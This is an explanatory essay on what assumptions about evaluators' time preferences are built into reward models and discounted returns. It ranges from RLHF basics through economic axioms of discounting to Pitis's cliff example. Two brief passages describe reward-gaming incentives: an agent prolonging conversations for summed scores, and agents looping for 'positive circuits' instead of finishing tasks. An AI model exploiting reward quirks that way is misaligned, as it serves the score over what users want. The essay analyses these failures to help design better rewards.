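# What reward models should assume about how human evaluators value time

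## What a reward model assumes about time

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that gives an AI system's behaviour a numerical score. People compare or rate samples of the behaviour, a learning algorithm fits the function to their answers, and developers then train the system towards behaviour that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the rule for the reward by hand. Developers use human feedback for goals that people can recognise but cannot put into a formula, such as a helpful answer or a well-executed backflip.

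A robot may walk for minutes, and a software agent may work through hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. To train on a whole course of action, developers add up the rewards of its steps, and how they do so implies something about the evaluators, the people who gave the judgements. Weighting every step equally implies that evaluators do not care when a good thing happens. Shrinking the weights by a fixed percentage per step implies that they are impatient at a constant rate. Using one reward function throughout implies that their standards do not change. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades over whether real people are like this, but developers of reward models mostly settle the question by default.

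### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They showed people two video clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked in which clip better things happened. A neural network then had to give every step of every clip a reward, in such a way that the totals explained the choices. If $R_A$ is the sum of the step rewards in clip A, and $R_B$ the sum in clip B, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is

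$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two scores determining the odds.

Suppose the network currently gives the three steps of clip A the rewards 1, 0 and 2, and those of clip B the rewards 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 3 and 2, so the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the evaluator's actual answer. If she picks A, the loss is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31, and the fitting procedure adjusts the network more strongly. After many such adjustments, the rewards reproduce the evaluators' choices about as well as the network's capacity allows. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons, and these performed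 nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

If clip A's rewards arrive in the order 2, 0, 1 instead, the total is still 3 and the prediction is still 73%. But if an evaluator valued each step a tenth less than the one before, her chance of choosing A would be 67% with the large reward at the end and 71% with it at the start. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their formula can be read as modelling a human who is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. They add that including a discount, or inferring the evaluator's own, would also have been reasonable.

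This hardly matters for a clip of under two seconds, especially since the evaluators were told "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." But later work used the formula outside that setting. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the undiscounted total a segment's partial return and list a dozen influential works that assume human preferences depend only on it. (A later section covers their own proposal, that evaluators judge how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour.) *SP3O* (2026) still describes the partial-return assumption as standard in most work on preference-based learning.

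### From rewards to a return

Once the reward function exists, the agent needs a target that covers everything it does. The standard target is the return, a weighted sum of rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The discount function d(t) is the weight on a reward that arrives t steps from now. Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra step of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion.

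Mathematicians have reasons to prefer γ below 1 that are unrelated to impatience. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the main ones. If no single reward exceeds 1, the return of a task that never ends cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), whereas without discounting it could grow for ever. Chen and colleagues call this limit the effective horizon because it indicates how far ahead rewards still carry appreciable weight; at γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Discounting also makes the computation of values converge. The value of a situation equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the next situation, and an algorithm with a model of its environment can find these values by applying this rule repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which guarantees convergence when γ is below 1 but not when it equals 1. By the bound that Chen and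 colleagues give, cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most about 690 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999.

The experiments of Christiano and colleagues show how differently the fitted reward and the return can treat time. They fitted the reward model to the comparisons with no discount, then trained agents on that reward with γ = 0.995 for the robots and γ = 0.99 for the Atari games, the latter a standard setting. The games ran at 15 steps per second, so a factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward about every 4.6 seconds, and a point scored a minute from now counts for roughly a ten-thousandth of a point scored now. Fitting the reward model this way assumes that evaluators are indifferent to timing, while training the agent this way assumes that they are extremely impatient. Presumably nobody believed either assumption. The inconsistency did little harm in arcade games,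 but it could do much more in a task that lasts a week.

### When one score covers a whole response

The usual reward model for a chatbot, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, is a language model with a small added layer. It reads the prompt and the complete response and outputs a single number. Evaluators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses each response's number in place of the sum over steps. That number can reflect anything about the order of events inside the response, including a conclusion that comes too late or a joke that needs its set-up. Because there is no sum over steps, the model needs no assumption about time.

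*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, formally describes preference fine-tuning as a degenerate decision problem with one step and γ = 1. Any other γ would give the same result, because the only reward arrives at step zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, points out that many methods also treat each prompt as independent of the others. An evaluator's patience cannot matter when the problem covers only one exchange.

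The assumption about time starts to matter when the model becomes an agent that searches, runs code, reads the results and tries again, and somebody combines its scores across turns or tasks. For example, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each turn m a reward $r_m$ and defines the credit for turn j as the sum of $\gamma^{m-j} r_m$ from turn j to the end. This is the return again, with turns in place of video frames. The same analysis applies to process reward models, which score every step of a chain of reasoning, once a developer adds their scores together.

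A comparison determines only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert notes. But the constant matters when scores are added over a conversation. If every response's score rises by 1 and γ = 1, a twelve-turn conversation gains 12 points while a three-turn conversation gains 3. This gives the agent a reason to keep the user talking, although no human judgement has changed. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant either, because it cancels there too.

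Much current training avoids summing rewards over time by giving one reward at the end, for instance for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, and that this is mathematically harmless on a task that is certain to end. The return is then the final reward, however long the work took. This assumes that an evaluator who gets the right answer after four hundred steps is exactly as well off as one who gets it after four.

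### What the discount factor stands for

Suppose a coding agent can deliver a quick patch today or a thorough repair next week, and it keeps choosing the patch. The evaluators whose judgements trained it may have wanted working software sooner, even if its quality was lower. They may instead have judged under a deadline in spring and would rank the two differently by autumn. Or they may never have expressed a view on delay, and an engineer set the discount factor γ to 0.95 because training went more smoothly. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, but the right response differs. Developers should respect a real preference for speed and collect new judgements if the old ones are outdated, but they can change γ if it was only an engineering choice.

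In economics, a discount factor describes how strongly a person prefers to have things sooner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this factor, which researchers estimate, with the one in reinforcement learning, which is often a tuning parameter that the user picks. The two are easy to confuse because they share a symbol. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) objected that nobody had established that a fixed discount is a suitable model of human preferences.

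Evaluators' standards can change regardless of how patient they are, because even a perfectly patient person can come to want something else. Reinforcement learning was developed with fixed rewards, where the same action in the same situation earns the same number. Lambert writes that human preferences drift constantly, and they can shift even within one sitting, as an evaluator labels many examples in a row, though the fitting procedure treats her answers as independent. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 judgements in their Atari experiments, but they did so because the agent's behaviour had changed. Their method could not detect whether the evaluators' standards had changed too.

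There is plentiful evidence that engineers choose γ for the behaviour it produces. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that learn from rewards given directly by a human trainer, and asked which discounting makes the agent do the task the trainer has in mind. Trainers tend to give positive reward, so with little discounting an agent can earn more reward by repeating a loop of behaviour than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. Steeper discounting counters it, but choosing a discount for that reason implies nothing about how long the trainers are willing to wait.

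*GEM* (2025), a collection of practice environments for language-model agents, reports a case where discounting helped. A small model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and pushed the model towards binary search, the optimal strategy, which needs between five and six turns. Discounting hurt performance on harder tasks in *ProCredit* (2026), which presents a method for dividing credit among an agent's turns. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by roughly 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful ten-turn run receives 63% of the final reward, while the first turn of a twenty-turn run receives 38%, whether or not the task needed twenty turns. *ProCredit* calls this a "length tax". At this setting, runs were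 shorter than under a standard training method, by 9% for the smaller of two models and 20% for the larger. Task completion fell mainly on the medium and hard tasks, where the missing steps had been necessary.

Some users of such agents may dislike waiting, but their dislike is very unlikely to come to 5% per turn, especially since a discount per turn treats a two-second turn and a two-hour turn alike. The engineer's γ can still be legitimate. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which develops agents with other discount functions, finds exponential discounting adequate when a long task needs strong regularisation to keep training stable. But a γ chosen for that reason is not evidence of how evaluators value time.

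### Four properties of time preference

Before asking what a reward model should assume about evaluators, we need names for the regular patterns their preferences over time can follow. Suppose Priya's employer lets her choose between one day off and two days off a week later.

*Time separability* means that the value of one period does not depend on what happens in other periods. Priya's preferences are separable if a free day this week is worth the same to her whether or not she had last week off, which would not be true of most people. Separable preferences can still favor steadiness over time. Christiano and colleagues told evaluators of a robot arm that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A plain sum of step rewards can express that if the penalty grows faster than the distance. For example, if the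 penalty is the squared distance, distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while 1 and 1 give 2. But a sum of such rewards cannot express that a second day of rest matters less because there was a first.

The remaining properties concern how one answer relates to another, and it takes three questions to tell them apart.

| | Asked on | Options |
|---|---|---|
| March question | 1 March | One day off this week, or two days off next week |
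| Advance question | 1 March | One day off in the week of 10 May, or two days off the week after |
| May question | 10 May | One day off this week, or two days off next week |

*Stationarity* means that, at a given date, adding the same delay to both options never changes which one is preferred, so the March question and the advance question must get the same answer. *Time invariance* means that if delays are counted from the day of the choice, the same choice gets the same answer on any day, so the March and May answers must match. *Time consistency* means that the ranking of two dated options does not change as their dates approach. The advance question and the May question are about the same days off, so if Priya is time-consistent, she answers both the same way.

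Suppose that in March she takes the single day, but chooses the two days for May, ten weeks away. When May comes, she takes the single day again. This is a preference reversal, which people usually attribute to impulsiveness. Her preferences are time invariant but neither stationary nor time consistent. Now suppose she wants the single day in March because she is exhausted, but chooses the two days for May because she expects to have recovered by then. In May she still wants the two days. Her preferences are time consistent, since she follows her plan, but they are neither stationary nor time invariant. In a third case, she chooses the single day for both dates when asked in March, but by May she has a calmer job and prefers the longer break. Her preferences are stationary throughout but not time consistent.

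With two possible answers to three questions, either all the answers agree or exactly two of them do. So Priya has all three properties or just one, and never exactly two. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proves the general result: any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Write $(x,s) \sim_t (y,u)$ if, on date t, a person is indifferent between x on date s and y on date u. For all outcomes x and y, all delays a and b, and all dates t and t′, the statement

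$$(x,\,t+a) \sim_t (y,\,t+b)$$

holds exactly when

- $(x,\,t'+a) \sim_t (y,\,t'+b)$, under stationarity;
- $(x,\,t'+a) \sim_{t'} (y,\,t'+b)$, under time invariance;
- $(x,\,t+a) \sim_{t'} (y,\,t+b)$, under time consistency.

Under stationarity, a preference between two dated outcomes stays the same when only the outcome dates shift, both by the same amount. Under time consistency, it stays the same when only the evaluation date shifts, and under time invariance, when all three dates shift by the same amount. The proof applies two of these shifts in a row, each time starting from $(x,t+a) \sim_t (y,t+b)$.

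- Given stationarity and time invariance: by invariance the statement is equivalent to $(x,t'+a) \sim_{t'} (y,t'+b)$, and by stationarity on date t′ that is equivalent to $(x,t+a) \sim_{t'} (y,t+b)$, which is time consistency.
- Given stationarity and time consistency: by consistency it is equivalent to $(x,t+a) \sim_{t'} (y,t+b)$, and by stationarity to $(x,t'+a) \sim_{t'} (y,t'+b)$, which is time invariance.
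- Given time consistency and time invariance: by invariance it is equivalent to $(x,t'+a) \sim_{t'} (y,t'+b)$, and by consistency to $(x,t'+a) \sim_t (y,t'+b)$, which is stationarity.

The argument does not use separability, which is a different kind of restriction. A researcher who asks someone questions on a single day and finds that stationarity fails cannot yet conclude that the person is inconsistent, because that conclusion also requires time invariance. Halevy observes that most of the literature has taken time invariance for granted, and he tested it in a classroom experiment discussed in a later section.

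As a description of how evaluators value time, the standard return has all four properties. It is separable because it adds up step rewards, stationary because it weights them by γ^t (including when γ = 1), and time invariant because the same fitted reward function applies on every date. Time consistency then follows from the proposition.

### The positions

Defenders of one constant discount rate keep the assumptions of stationarity, separability and time invariance, and argue that a rational evaluator would accept them. Pitis starts from seven axioms about rational choice over time and derives a more general discount that can vary with the agent's situation. Those who model evaluators as hyperbolic discounters give up stationarity and use weights such as 1/(1+kt), which fall steeply at first and slowly later. Others give up separability and let the reward depend on the whole history, whereas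 the usual Markov reward depends only on the current step. Still others give up time invariance and allow that the same evaluator may want different things in March and in May.

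## The case for one constant discount rate

Economists have used a constant discount rate since 1937, when Paul Samuelson proposed adding up a person's utilities over time and shrinking each by the same proportion for every period of delay. Samuelson didn't defend the idea. Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that Samuelson called many of his own assumptions arbitrary and disavowed any connection with welfare. The defences came later, mainly between 1955 and 1982. They prove that anyone whose choices meet certain seemingly mild conditions must choose as if maximising a sum in which utility after t periods has weight γ^t. A developer who accepts those conditions, as a description of evaluators or of what evaluators would want on reflection, can no longer choose the shape of the discount function.

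### Koopmans's axioms

The best-known conditions come from the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He considered programmes that specify what happens in every period of an infinite future, and showed that simple postulates about their utility imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. For an evaluator, a programme could be the help she gets from an AI assistant each week, for ever. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains the five postulates for a planner who weighs generations against each other. Applied to one evaluator, they come to this:

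- *Continuity*: a slight change to a programme changes its utility only slightly. This rules out an evaluator for whom the smallest loss of accuracy outweighs any gain in speed.
- *Sensitivity*: what happens in the first week can make a difference. This rules out an evaluator who cares only about the level of help the assistant eventually settles at.
- *Non-complementarity*: the ranking of two first weeks does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the first week. This rules out an evaluator who wants a detailed report next week only if this week's was brief.
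- *Stationarity*: if two programmes begin with the same week, removing that week and bringing everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged. This rules out an evaluator who prefers one finished task now to two next week, but two tasks in week 31 to one in week 30.
- *Boundedness*: there is a best programme and a worst one. This rules out rewards that can grow without limit.

Non-complementarity is slightly too weak to guarantee a sum, because an evaluator's impatience could still depend on how good her prospects are. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) uses a stronger separability condition, under which what she would give up this week for a gain next week does not depend on anything from the third week on. It also replaces boundedness with the requirement that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on any preference.

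Their proof derives a formula from the conditions. Here *abx* denotes the programme that gives *a* in the first week, *b* in the second and the stream *x* after that.

1. Put the same week *m* in front of *abx* and *cdx*. By stationarity, *mabx* and *mcdx* rank as *abx* and *cdx* do, and by separability that ranking does not depend on *x*. So trade-offs between weeks two and three are also independent of all other weeks. Repeating the step extends this to every pair of neighbouring weeks.
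2. These pairs overlap. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 extends the independence from overlapping sets of weeks to all sets, and preferences with that much independence have an additive form, $V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + \dots$, possibly with a different function for each week.
3. Now take programmes that share their first week and continue with some stream *x*. The additive formula ranks them by $V_2(x_1) + V_3(x_2) + \dots$, and by stationarity this ranking must agree with the one given by $V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + \dots$. Two additive formulas that always agree can differ only in their scale and zero points. So $V_2 = \rho V_1$, $V_3 = \rho V_2$ and so on, with the same ρ throughout.

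Writing *u* for $V_1$, the value of a programme is

$$u(x_1) + \rho\, u(x_2) + \rho^2 u(x_3) + \dots$$

This is the return, with *u* as the reward and ρ as the discount factor. Because ρ applies to everything that happens in a week, the evaluator must discount accuracy, courtesy and speed at the same rate.

We have not yet shown that ρ is below 1. Let R(a) be the value of getting *a* every week for ever. The first week contributes u(a), and the rest is the same programme delayed by a week, so R(a) = u(a) + ρR(a). If ρ were 1, u(a) would be zero for every *a*, so the first week could not matter, which contradicts sensitivity. If ρ were above 1, R(a) = u(a)/(1−ρ) would fall as u(a) rose. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days, but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. So ρ must be below 1.

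This last step assumes that the future never ends. When a task is certain to finish, an undiscounted sum is well defined, and the common practice of setting γ = 1 for such tasks does not conflict with the rest of Koopmans's reasoning.

### Single dated outcomes

Experimenters usually ask people to choose between single rewards at different dates, such as $100 now or $120 in a week, because nobody can compare infinite programmes in a laboratory. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein gave the axioms for such choices in 1982. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, describes their system as four common conditions for having a utility function, plus stationarity. A person who meets the four conditions can rank all the options without cycles, prefers more to less, prefers good things sooner, and does not switch abruptly when an amount or a date changes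 slightly. If she also satisfies stationarity, she ranks outcome *x* at date *t* by δ^t·u(x), where δ is a constant discount factor.

But the theorem leaves δ almost entirely open. If utilities are positive, raising every value to the same positive power *p* keeps the options in the same order, and

$$\left(\delta^t u(x)\right)^p = \left(\delta^p\right)^t u(x)^p.$$

The right-hand side is again a discounted utility, with discount factor δ^p and utility u^p. We can turn δ into any number between 0 and 1 by choosing *p*.

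Suppose Ana discounts by 19% a week (δ = 0.81) and her utility is the number of dollars. She values $100 now at 100 and $121 next week at 98.01, so she takes the $100. Ben discounts by 10% a week (δ = 0.9) and his utility is the square root of the number of dollars. He values the same options at 10 and 9.9, so he also takes the $100. Ana and Ben agree on every choice between single dated rewards, so no such choice can show which of them is more patient.

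The trick fails with streams of rewards, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. The discount factor is unique in the theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues. So a developer who wants to learn γ from evaluators has to either ask about courses of action that bring value at several moments or find out the utility function some other way.

### Strotz's argument from consistency

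Koopmans's stationarity concerns comparisons made on a single day. Five years earlier, Robert Strotz had asked when a person who keeps reconsidering her plan will go on confirming it. Assume time invariance: on every date she gives a reward *t* steps away the same weight d(t), with d(0) = 1. On date 0, the rewards due on dates *t* and *t*+1 have weights d(t) and d(t+1). When date *t* arrives, their weights are 1 and d(1). If the two ratios differ, we can find a pair of rewards that she ranks one way on date 0 and the other way on date *t*. So time consistency requires

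$$\frac{d(t+1)}{d(t)} = d(1) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and if we call this constant γ, then d(t) = γ^t. Conversely, exponential weights are always consistent, because letting time pass multiplies all of them by the same number.

The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+t), with *t* in days, lead to inconsistent choices between 10 points on day 5 and 15 points on day 6. On day 0 the options are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and 15/7 ≈ 2.14, so the later one wins. On day 5 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so the earlier one wins. Someone who starts with a claim to the 10 points would pay a small fee to exchange it for the 15, then pay again on day 5 to change back. She ends up with her original claim, minus two fees. Economists came to favour exponential discounting because it prevents this kind of exploitation. Callender explains that they regard a high discount rate as a person's own business but criticise inconsistency.

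An inconsistent agent can lose much more than two fees. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and weights both steps equally. At each step it can carry on or stop and collect a reward. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Because the next reward is always bigger, the agent always carries on, intending to stop at the next step, and never collects anything. An agent with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 would carry on twice and then take the 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, but that serious failures of this kind seem rare, presumably because few strategic games have such a reward structure.

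Strotz's conclusion depends on time invariance, and Lattimore and Hutter work out what consistency permits without it. They allow a separate list of weights for each date *k* on which the agent decides, where $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent gives on date *k* to a reward on date *t*. Their theorem is that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each *k*, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

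$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The weights on the remaining dates must keep their original proportions, but those proportions can be anything. When the weights depend only on delay, the theorem reduces to Strotz's result, with weights of the form γ^t.

Suppose an evaluator is preparing a product launch on 1 June, and a repair that arrives after the launch is worth a fifth as much to her as one that arrives before it. A week's delay in the middle of May makes no difference to her, but a week's delay that pushes the repair past 1 June removes 80% of its value. Her preferences are therefore not stationary, and no γ^t matches them. But she makes the same judgement in March, April and May, so she never abandons a plan and nobody can exploit her. A developer can represent her preferences without changing γ by letting the reward for a repair depend on its date.

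Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights change little from one step to the next, the agent loses little value by the standard it had at the start. Rounding errors in computing γ^t, for example, cannot lead to endless delay.

### The normative reading

As a description of behaviour, the constant rate has few defenders left. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, credit the exponential model with simplicity, wide applicability and a single criterion of welfare, but treat its descriptive failure as settled and ask which other model best explains what people do. (The laboratory evidence turns out to be less simple than that, and has a section of its own.)

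The usual defence of a constant discount rate is that exponential discounting describes what evaluators would endorse on reflection. On this view, a preference reversal is a mistake, and a reward model that reproduced it would train an agent to make the same mistake on the evaluators' behalf. Pitis criticises the fixed discount factor but makes the same general point that humans regularly violate rationality, so their failure to fit the discounted sum does not invalidate it as a standard. He also notes that the normative case is incomplete because most axiomatic defences of discounting assume certain outcomes, while an agent's outcomes are usually uncertain.

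The single criterion of welfare is probably the most valuable of the three merits for reward models, because a time-consistent evaluator gives the developer only one target. If an evaluator wants a thorough repair when asked on Monday and a quick patch when asked on Friday, the developer has two conflicting targets and no neutral way to choose between them.

Evaluators might endorse stationarity on reflection if they accept *temporal neutrality*, the view that the timing of a good or a harm has no importance of its own. Callender thinks stationarity has little appeal by itself, but derives it from two versions of this view that philosophers already defend. In the tensed version, an event's closeness to the present should not matter, so a preference between two dated outcomes must survive as the present moves towards them. This is time consistency. In the tenseless version, the calendar date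 should not matter, which is time invariance. By Halevy's result, time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, and with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms they imply exponential discounting.

Callender nevertheless argues in his 2021 paper that other forms of discounting are often rational. He objects to his derivation's assumption of time consistency because people change. He used to prefer chocolate ice cream to coffee and now does not, and it would be odd to call that irrational. He challenges time invariance with Strotz's example of birthday champagne, which loses much of its value if it arrives late. One reply, which Callender takes from the philosopher Katie Steele, is to count champagne on a birthday as a different and better outcome than champagne on another day. The date then affects the utility, and the discount rate can stay constant. The same reply applies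 to the product launch.

*Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) shows that changing tastes do not force a change in the discount rate either. Webb's example is the US Office of Management and Budget, which currently suggests a constant 2% a year for evaluating public projects, even though the officials who apply the rate change and have different preferences. He considers choices about when to have an improvement, such as during next year or during the two years after that. Under a fixed schedule of discount factors, the choice depends only on the schedule, not on what the improvement is or how much the official values it. Webb proves that, given some basic conditions, committing to a schedule is equivalent to requiring that this choice be the same on every day, with delays counted from the day of the decision, even if tastes have changed. A constant rate also requires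 that the ranking of two fixed periods not change as they approach. Britain's official rates violate this second condition because they fall from 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years to 3%, and then to 2.5% from 76 years.

Developers could follow the American pattern by refitting the reward model whenever evaluators' standards change and keeping γ fixed. The agent's plans would still change with each refit, but only because the evaluators wanted something different.

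### An example against stationarity

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, sees some appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. He imagines someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like a glass today. She will have wine in nine days, so she would prefer none in ten days. Postponing the choice by ten days reverses her preference, which violates stationarity. But when the tenth day comes she will still want no wine, so her preferences are time consistent.

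Halevy's result implies that a person whose preferences are time consistent but not stationary must violate time invariance. The wine drinker does violate it in a way, because today she wants wine the same day, and in ten days she will not. But her tastes are the same throughout, and only what she drank the day before differs. According to Schwarz, the confusion comes from asking whether she prefers X at one time to Y at another without specifying what happens around them. Halevy writes in a footnote that he does not impose separability. Schwarz replies that he tacitly assumes it, because ranking isolated dated outcomes makes sense only if what happens around them is irrelevant.

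Halevy's proof is still valid, because it holds for any ranking of dated outcomes. The objection is to an inference that readers are likely to add, from "her tastes are stable" to "she satisfies time invariance". If we describe her options as whole histories, including the past, stable tastes and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. Using Koopmans's programmes would not justify the inference, because they begin today and leave out yesterday's wine.

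Defenders of the constant rate can accept all of this. The wine drinker discounts in the usual way, but how much she values a glass depends on what she drank the day before. A reward model can represent that if its description of the current step includes what she drank yesterday. Lattimore and Hutter introduce their own framework with a similar case, a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but does not want either two evenings running. They make the reward for each choice depend on the previous evening's meal, and can then discount the rewards in the ordinary way. Such cases undermine Koopmans's argument for the discounted sum, which relies on separability and stationarity for the outcomes themselves, but they don't affect Strotz's argument about the weights. To handle them, the developer has to know which parts of the past matter to evaluators, and that can be hard to find out.

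### Whether to discount at all

All these arguments allow a constant rate of zero, at least on tasks that end. Many philosophers and early economists held that zero is the only defensible rate of *pure time preference*, the preference for having something sooner just because it is sooner. In 1948 the economist Roy Harrod called the discounting of utility "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Traeger (2012) quotes him with approval and argues that a fully rational person would have no pure time preference, using axioms about choice under uncertainty and no ethical premises.

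Preston Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, illustrates the dispute with cookies. A researcher offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow, and you take one now, mainly because you get it sooner. She then offers one cookie in seven days or two in eight, and you choose to wait for two. Social scientists who favour exponential discounting see a problem only when you give the second answer, because it is inconsistent with the first. Greene objects to the first answer itself, because you have accepted what you consider less pleasure for an arbitrary reason. He also thinks that anyone who permits the first answer should permit the second. If two people may reasonably discount at different rates, it is hard to say why one person must always use the same rate.

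This puts a constant positive rate in an awkward position between zero discounting and no restriction at all. Greene denies that temporal neutrality can support such a rate. John Rawls, for example, held that when something happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Greene suggests that citing Rawls to support a constant positive rate is like citing an anarchist, who considers all taxation theft, to support a flat tax. Greene was answering the 2021 version of Callender's argument, but the later derivation has the same difficulty. Callender himself describes a stricter form of neutrality that would force the rate to zero.

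Callender (2021) replied to the neutralists that pure time preferences do not exist. People who want things sooner are also thinking of ageing, death or a change of circumstances, so a ban on pure time preference would apply to nobody. Greene answers that a preference is partly arbitrary if nearness is one of the reasons for it. Smartt (2022) also finds Callender's rejection of the neutralists' principle not well enough supported. Greene concludes that the disagreement depends on whether we can ever criticise the content of someone's preferences, as opposed to their consistency. Developers of reward models have a practical reason to be cautious about setting evaluators' impatience to zero on philosophical grounds. The model is supposed to capture what evaluators want, and this would overrule them.

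Some defenders of impatience argue that you may reasonably care less about your distant future because, as memories fade and character changes, less of your present self will be around to enjoy it. *Rationality and Future Discounting*, an article in *Topoi*, calls this roughly the best justification available, but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation. That version therefore does not support a constant rate.

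Koopmans's axioms supply a different defence, which applies to infinite futures. HET Website reads one of them, sensitivity, as an ethical condition, because without discounting a planner could justify starving one generation for tiny gains that last forever. Infinite sums also pose a technical difficulty, which Lattimore and Hutter can avoid without discounting only by restricting themselves to environments where expected rewards eventually die away. Both points matter for an agent that runs indefinitely, but they give no reason to discount within a task that ends within days.

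Risk provides a reason for a constant discount rate that even neutralists accept. In his lecture notes *Time Preferences*, Dean (2022) supposes that the world has a constant probability 1−δ of ending in each period. The expected value of an outcome *t* periods away is then δ^t·u(c), which is exponential discounting without any impatience. For an agent, the corresponding event would be somebody cancelling the task. But this kind of discount belongs in the agent's model of the world. If that model already includes a 1% chance of cancellation at each step, also discounting the reward by γ = 0.99 per step counts the risk twice and produces an effective factor of about 0.98.

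Much apparent impatience also disappears when the reward measures what the evaluator values. Greene cites the philosopher John Broome, who observed that economists typically discount commodities while philosophers think of well-being, and that one can consistently discount commodities without discounting well-being. Suppose a software repair will save a team one hour a day until the old system shuts down in 100 days. Delivered today it saves 100 hours, and delivered in ten days it saves 90. An evaluator can therefore prefer it today without having any time preference. If the reward model counts the hours saved, γ = 1 represents her preference exactly. If it gives a fixed reward on delivery, a developer might choose γ to match the 10% loss over the first ten days. The agent would then value a repair delivered on day 50 at 59% of the full amount, when it is worth half, and one delivered on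 day 100 at 35%, when it would save no time.

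## The case for a discount rate that varies with the situation

Strotz argued for a constant rate on the assumption that a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter allowed the weights to depend on calendar dates, and other theorists tie them to events, so the weight given to the future after a step can depend on what the step was. On this view, a rational evaluator sticks to her plans, but she can discount a week of testing at a different rate from a week of waiting for approval.

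### The Cliff Example

Pitis makes the case with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. It can take a high, middle or low path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back up. Staying on the high path for ever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. These numbers look less arbitrary if the high path is a company's old database, the middle path is a half-finished migration in which little works, the low path is the new database, and each step lasts a month. The company most wants the new database, but it would rather keep the old one for ever than be stuck halfway.

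Pitis also gives utilities for mixed routes. In the database version, finishing a half-done migration immediately is worth 80, and migrating from the old database without a pause is worth 70. Waiting a month first lowers each utility by 10, to 70 and 60.

Suppose we try to represent all this with one reward for each kind of month and a fixed discount factor γ. Waiting halfway for a month and then finishing is worth 70, which must equal the reward for the halfway month plus γ times 80. So a halfway month has the reward 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, a month on the old database has the reward 60 − 70γ. The difference is

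$$(70 - 80\gamma) - (60 - 70\gamma) = 10(1-\gamma),$$

which is positive for every γ below 1. A halfway month therefore earns more than a month on the old database. Over an endless future the gap grows by a factor of 1/(1−γ), so the model values being stuck halfway at exactly 10 points more than keeping the old database, whatever γ is. The company values it at 50 points less.

| Course of action | True utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
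|---|---|---|
| New database for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Halfway, finish at once | 80 | 80 |
| Halfway, wait a month, then finish | 70 | 70 |
| Old database, migrate at once | 70 | 70 |
| Old database, wait a month, then migrate | 60 | 60 |
| Halfway for ever | 0 | −20 |
| Old database for ever | 50 | −30 |

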